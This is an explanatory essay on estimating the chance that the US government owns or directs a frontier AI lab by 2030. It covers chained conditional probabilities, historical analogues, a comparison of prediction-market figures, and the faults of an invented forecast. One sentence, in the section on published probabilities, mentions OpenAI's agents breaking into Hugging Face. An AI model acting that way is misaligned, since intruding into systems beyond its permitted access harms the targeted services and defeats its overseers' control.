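Suppose a forecaster gives the first step a 60 percent chance. If it happens, the second has a 30 percent chance, and if both happen, the third has a 50 percent chance. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. The probability of state ownership by this route is

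0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09,

or 9 percent.

Past cases can inform each number separately, and different cases matter at different steps.

| Step | Past cases that help | What would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI looks decisive | The bomb in 1941 and the missile gap, when officials acted on fears that turned out to be exaggerated | Military exercises in which better AI doesn't change who wins |
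| Weaker controls look insufficient | The bomb in 1946, against SAGE, bombers and spy satellites | Labs that obey orders, or a law that lets officials block a release and works when they use it |
| The takeover succeeds | Railways in 1917, the Navy's failed radio bill in 1918, steel in 1952 | A vote in Congress against buying a lab, or a court ruling against a seizure |

The Manhattan Project is relevant to the first two steps but has very little bearing on the third, because the wartime government had no shareholders to buy out. Suppose that, without considering the Manhattan Project, the forecaster would have put the second number at 20 percent instead of 30, because officials left the builders of other vital systems in private hands. The forecast would then be 6 percent, so the analogy adds three percentage points. With the steps written out, anyone who disagrees can see which number to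 dispute.

Case counts give another figure, such as the 3 percent that follows from finding no nationalization among 35 American innovations. Averaging it with the 9 percent uses the same cases twice if they have already shaped the three numbers. It is better to keep the case count as a check and look for a mistake if the two results are far apart.

### Why the numbers are conditional

The second number is the chance that officials will find weaker controls insufficient if they already see AI as militarily decisive. If they would never find those controls insufficient without first seeing AI that way, the overall chance that they will find them insufficient is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. A forecaster who multiplied by 18 percent instead of 30 percent would count the first step twice and get about 5 percent.

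The third number is easier to get wrong. It is the chance that Congress would agree to buy a frontier lab in a year when frightened officials have decided that nothing else will work. Members of Congress would probably have seen the same evidence, so the chance should be higher than in an ordinary year, when it might be 5 percent. Using 5 percent would reduce the forecast to just under 1 percent.

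The same development can also make one step more likely and another less likely. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, four of the eleven workshop participants thought that AI able to speed up research tenfold might arrive before the government had organized a project to build it. A sudden jump in ability would make officials more likely to see AI as decisive, but would leave them less time to act before the technology spread. A forecaster who raises the first number because AI is moving fast should therefore reconsider the third.

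Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the result. If the second rises from 30 to 60 percent, perhaps because a lab has secretly defied an order, the forecast rises from 9 to 18 percent. If the first rises from 60 to 80 percent, the forecast rises only to 12 percent. A forecaster with little confidence in any of the three numbers could give a range, which is more honest than 9 percent alone. A low set (40, 10 and 30 percent) gives about 1 percent, and a high set (80, 50 and 70 percent) gives 28 percent.

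The three steps also leave out any takeover without a military motive. The government might buy a lab that had run out of money, as it did with General Motors. A forecaster who gives such takeovers an additional 2 percent chance should add that to the estimate, for a total of 11 percent.

### The same steps for state direction

A government has already directed a private lab once, during the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5. A forecast therefore needs a stricter criterion, such as officials overruling a frontier lab's board for at least six consecutive months before the end of 2030.

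The first step stays at 60 percent. The second splits three ways. In the futures where officials see AI as decisive, the forecaster already thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they will want ownership. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they will want to direct the labs without owning them, and a 20 percent chance that contracts and published rules will satisfy them. Direction needs no purchase money and interferes less with shareholders, so its chance of success might be 70 percent. The result is

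0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21,

or 21 percent. This leaves out attempts at ownership that fail and end in direction, and also orders that officials give after an accident for reasons that have nothing to do with war.

The two forecasts need to stay separate because the same news can move them in opposite directions. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have the power to stop a lab's products and less need to own the lab. The forecaster might then cut the 30 percent to 15, raise the 50 percent to 70, and raise the chance of carrying out direction to 90. The chance of state ownership would fall from 9 percent to about 5, while the chance of state direction would rise from 21 percent to 38. Someone who had published only a combined "30 percent chance of a takeover" would now publish 42 percent, and a reader worried about nationalization would wrongly conclude that state ownership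 had become more likely.

### Published probabilities

Several groups and markets have published probabilities for related outcomes, but none matches either forecast above. The most careful come from the 2025 workshop run by Anderson-Samways and Delaney. They asked participants to assume that the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold (AIR-10) would appear in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that it would be "built and acquired via a [US government]-led project." The average answer was 34 percent, with professional forecasters averaging 28 percent and policy experts 40 percent. Participants also gave ranges, which ran on average from 11 to 61 percent.

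The most popular question about control is Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025). The forecast was 20 percent in November 2025 and 23 percent in June 2026, when it appeared in a list beside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* An older Metaculus question asks whether the first AGI will come from a group inside a nationalized organization, but it specifies neither a country nor a deadline.

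The play-money market Manifold asks *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030?* Under its detailed rules, ordinary contracts don't count as taking control, but a forced shutdown or an agency copying OpenAI's models does. A second Manifold question, which the financial site CoinRithm republishes as *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, doesn't define "top" or "nationalized" in its title.

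Traders can also bet real money on Kalshi. According to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), the market pays out if the government takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. The price implied a 37 percent chance on March 18, 2026, and a 40 percent chance in a later summary by Octagon AI.

| Outcome | Date of figure | Forecasters | Probability |
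|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) | 2025 | 11 | 34% |
| Nationalization midway through that project (same workshop) | 2025 | 11 | 4% |
| Control of any US AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 111 | 23% |
| First AGI developer is part of a nationalized organization (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 69 | 12% |
| Control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 (Manifold) | April 2025 | 84 | 30% |
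| "Functional" control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 (Manifold) | April 2026 | 4 | 14% |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi, from Octagon AI) | June 2026 | Not given | 40% |
| A top US lab nationalized by 2030 (Manifold, from CoinRithm) | June 2026 | 39 | 65% |

The highest figure comes from one of the vaguest questions. A list beside Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* showed that question at 42 percent in January 2025, and it is hard to say what traders have become more confident of since then.

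The Kalshi figure rests on a few hundred dollars of trades at most, though it looks more serious because people paid for it. They had traded only 419 contracts, each of which pays one dollar if it wins. The implied probability fell by nine percentage points on April 16 and rose by nine on April 18, and Octagon AI found no reason for either move.

The OpenAI market rose by 15 percentage points on June 4, 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. The government had done nothing new that day. Traders may have learned something from his arguments, but a forecaster who cites both the essay and the market as evidence is partly counting the essay twice.

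None of these figures can be used as the probability that the government will own a frontier lab by the end of 2030. The Metaculus figure of 23 percent is the best available for control in a loose sense, since more than a hundred people contributed to it. But it dates from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Ownership is normally a form of control, so an ownership estimate well above 23 percent needs an explanation, though the later deadline could account for some of the gap.

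### Faults a reviewer should look for

Here is an invented forecast with five common faults.

> There is a 13 percent chance that the US will nationalize AGI by 2030. AI is as decisive in war as the atomic bomb, so officials are 80 percent likely to see it as a weapon. The Manhattan Project shows that they take over such weapons, and AI is very similar to the bomb, so I give that step 80 percent too. Congress rarely approves purchases this large, so I give approval 20 percent. Each new Pentagon contract supports my view, and a quiet year would only mean that the project is secret.

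| Fault | Where it appears | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined outcome | "Nationalize AGI" could mean buying a lab or directing one | State the level of control, the companies and the date |
| One analogue | Only the Manhattan Project supports the second number | List several cases and their outcomes before estimating |
| Double counting of similarity | AI's likeness to the bomb raises both the first and the second number | Use each resemblance once, at the step it affects |
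| Conditional steps treated as independent | The 20 percent describes Congress in ordinary times | Ask what Congress would do if the earlier steps had happened |
| No observation that would lower the estimate | Contracts and silence both count in favor | Name an event in advance that would reduce the number |

The double counting inflates this forecast, while the figure for Congress probably lowers it too much. These errors could offset each other and leave the 13 percent close to a sensible answer by luck, so a reviewer should check the steps even when the total looks reasonable.

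The last fault is the easiest to test with arithmetic. If an event would raise a forecast, its absence has to lower it, because today's forecast is an average over both possibilities. Take a forecaster who gives state ownership 9 percent and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a congressional committee will approve a bill to buy a lab by the end of 2027. If the forecaster would then go up to 30 percent, the figure without such a bill, x, must satisfy

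0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × x = 0.09,

so x is 0.0375. A forecaster who reaches January 2028 without a committee vote, and has learned nothing else that matters, should therefore go down to about 4 percent.
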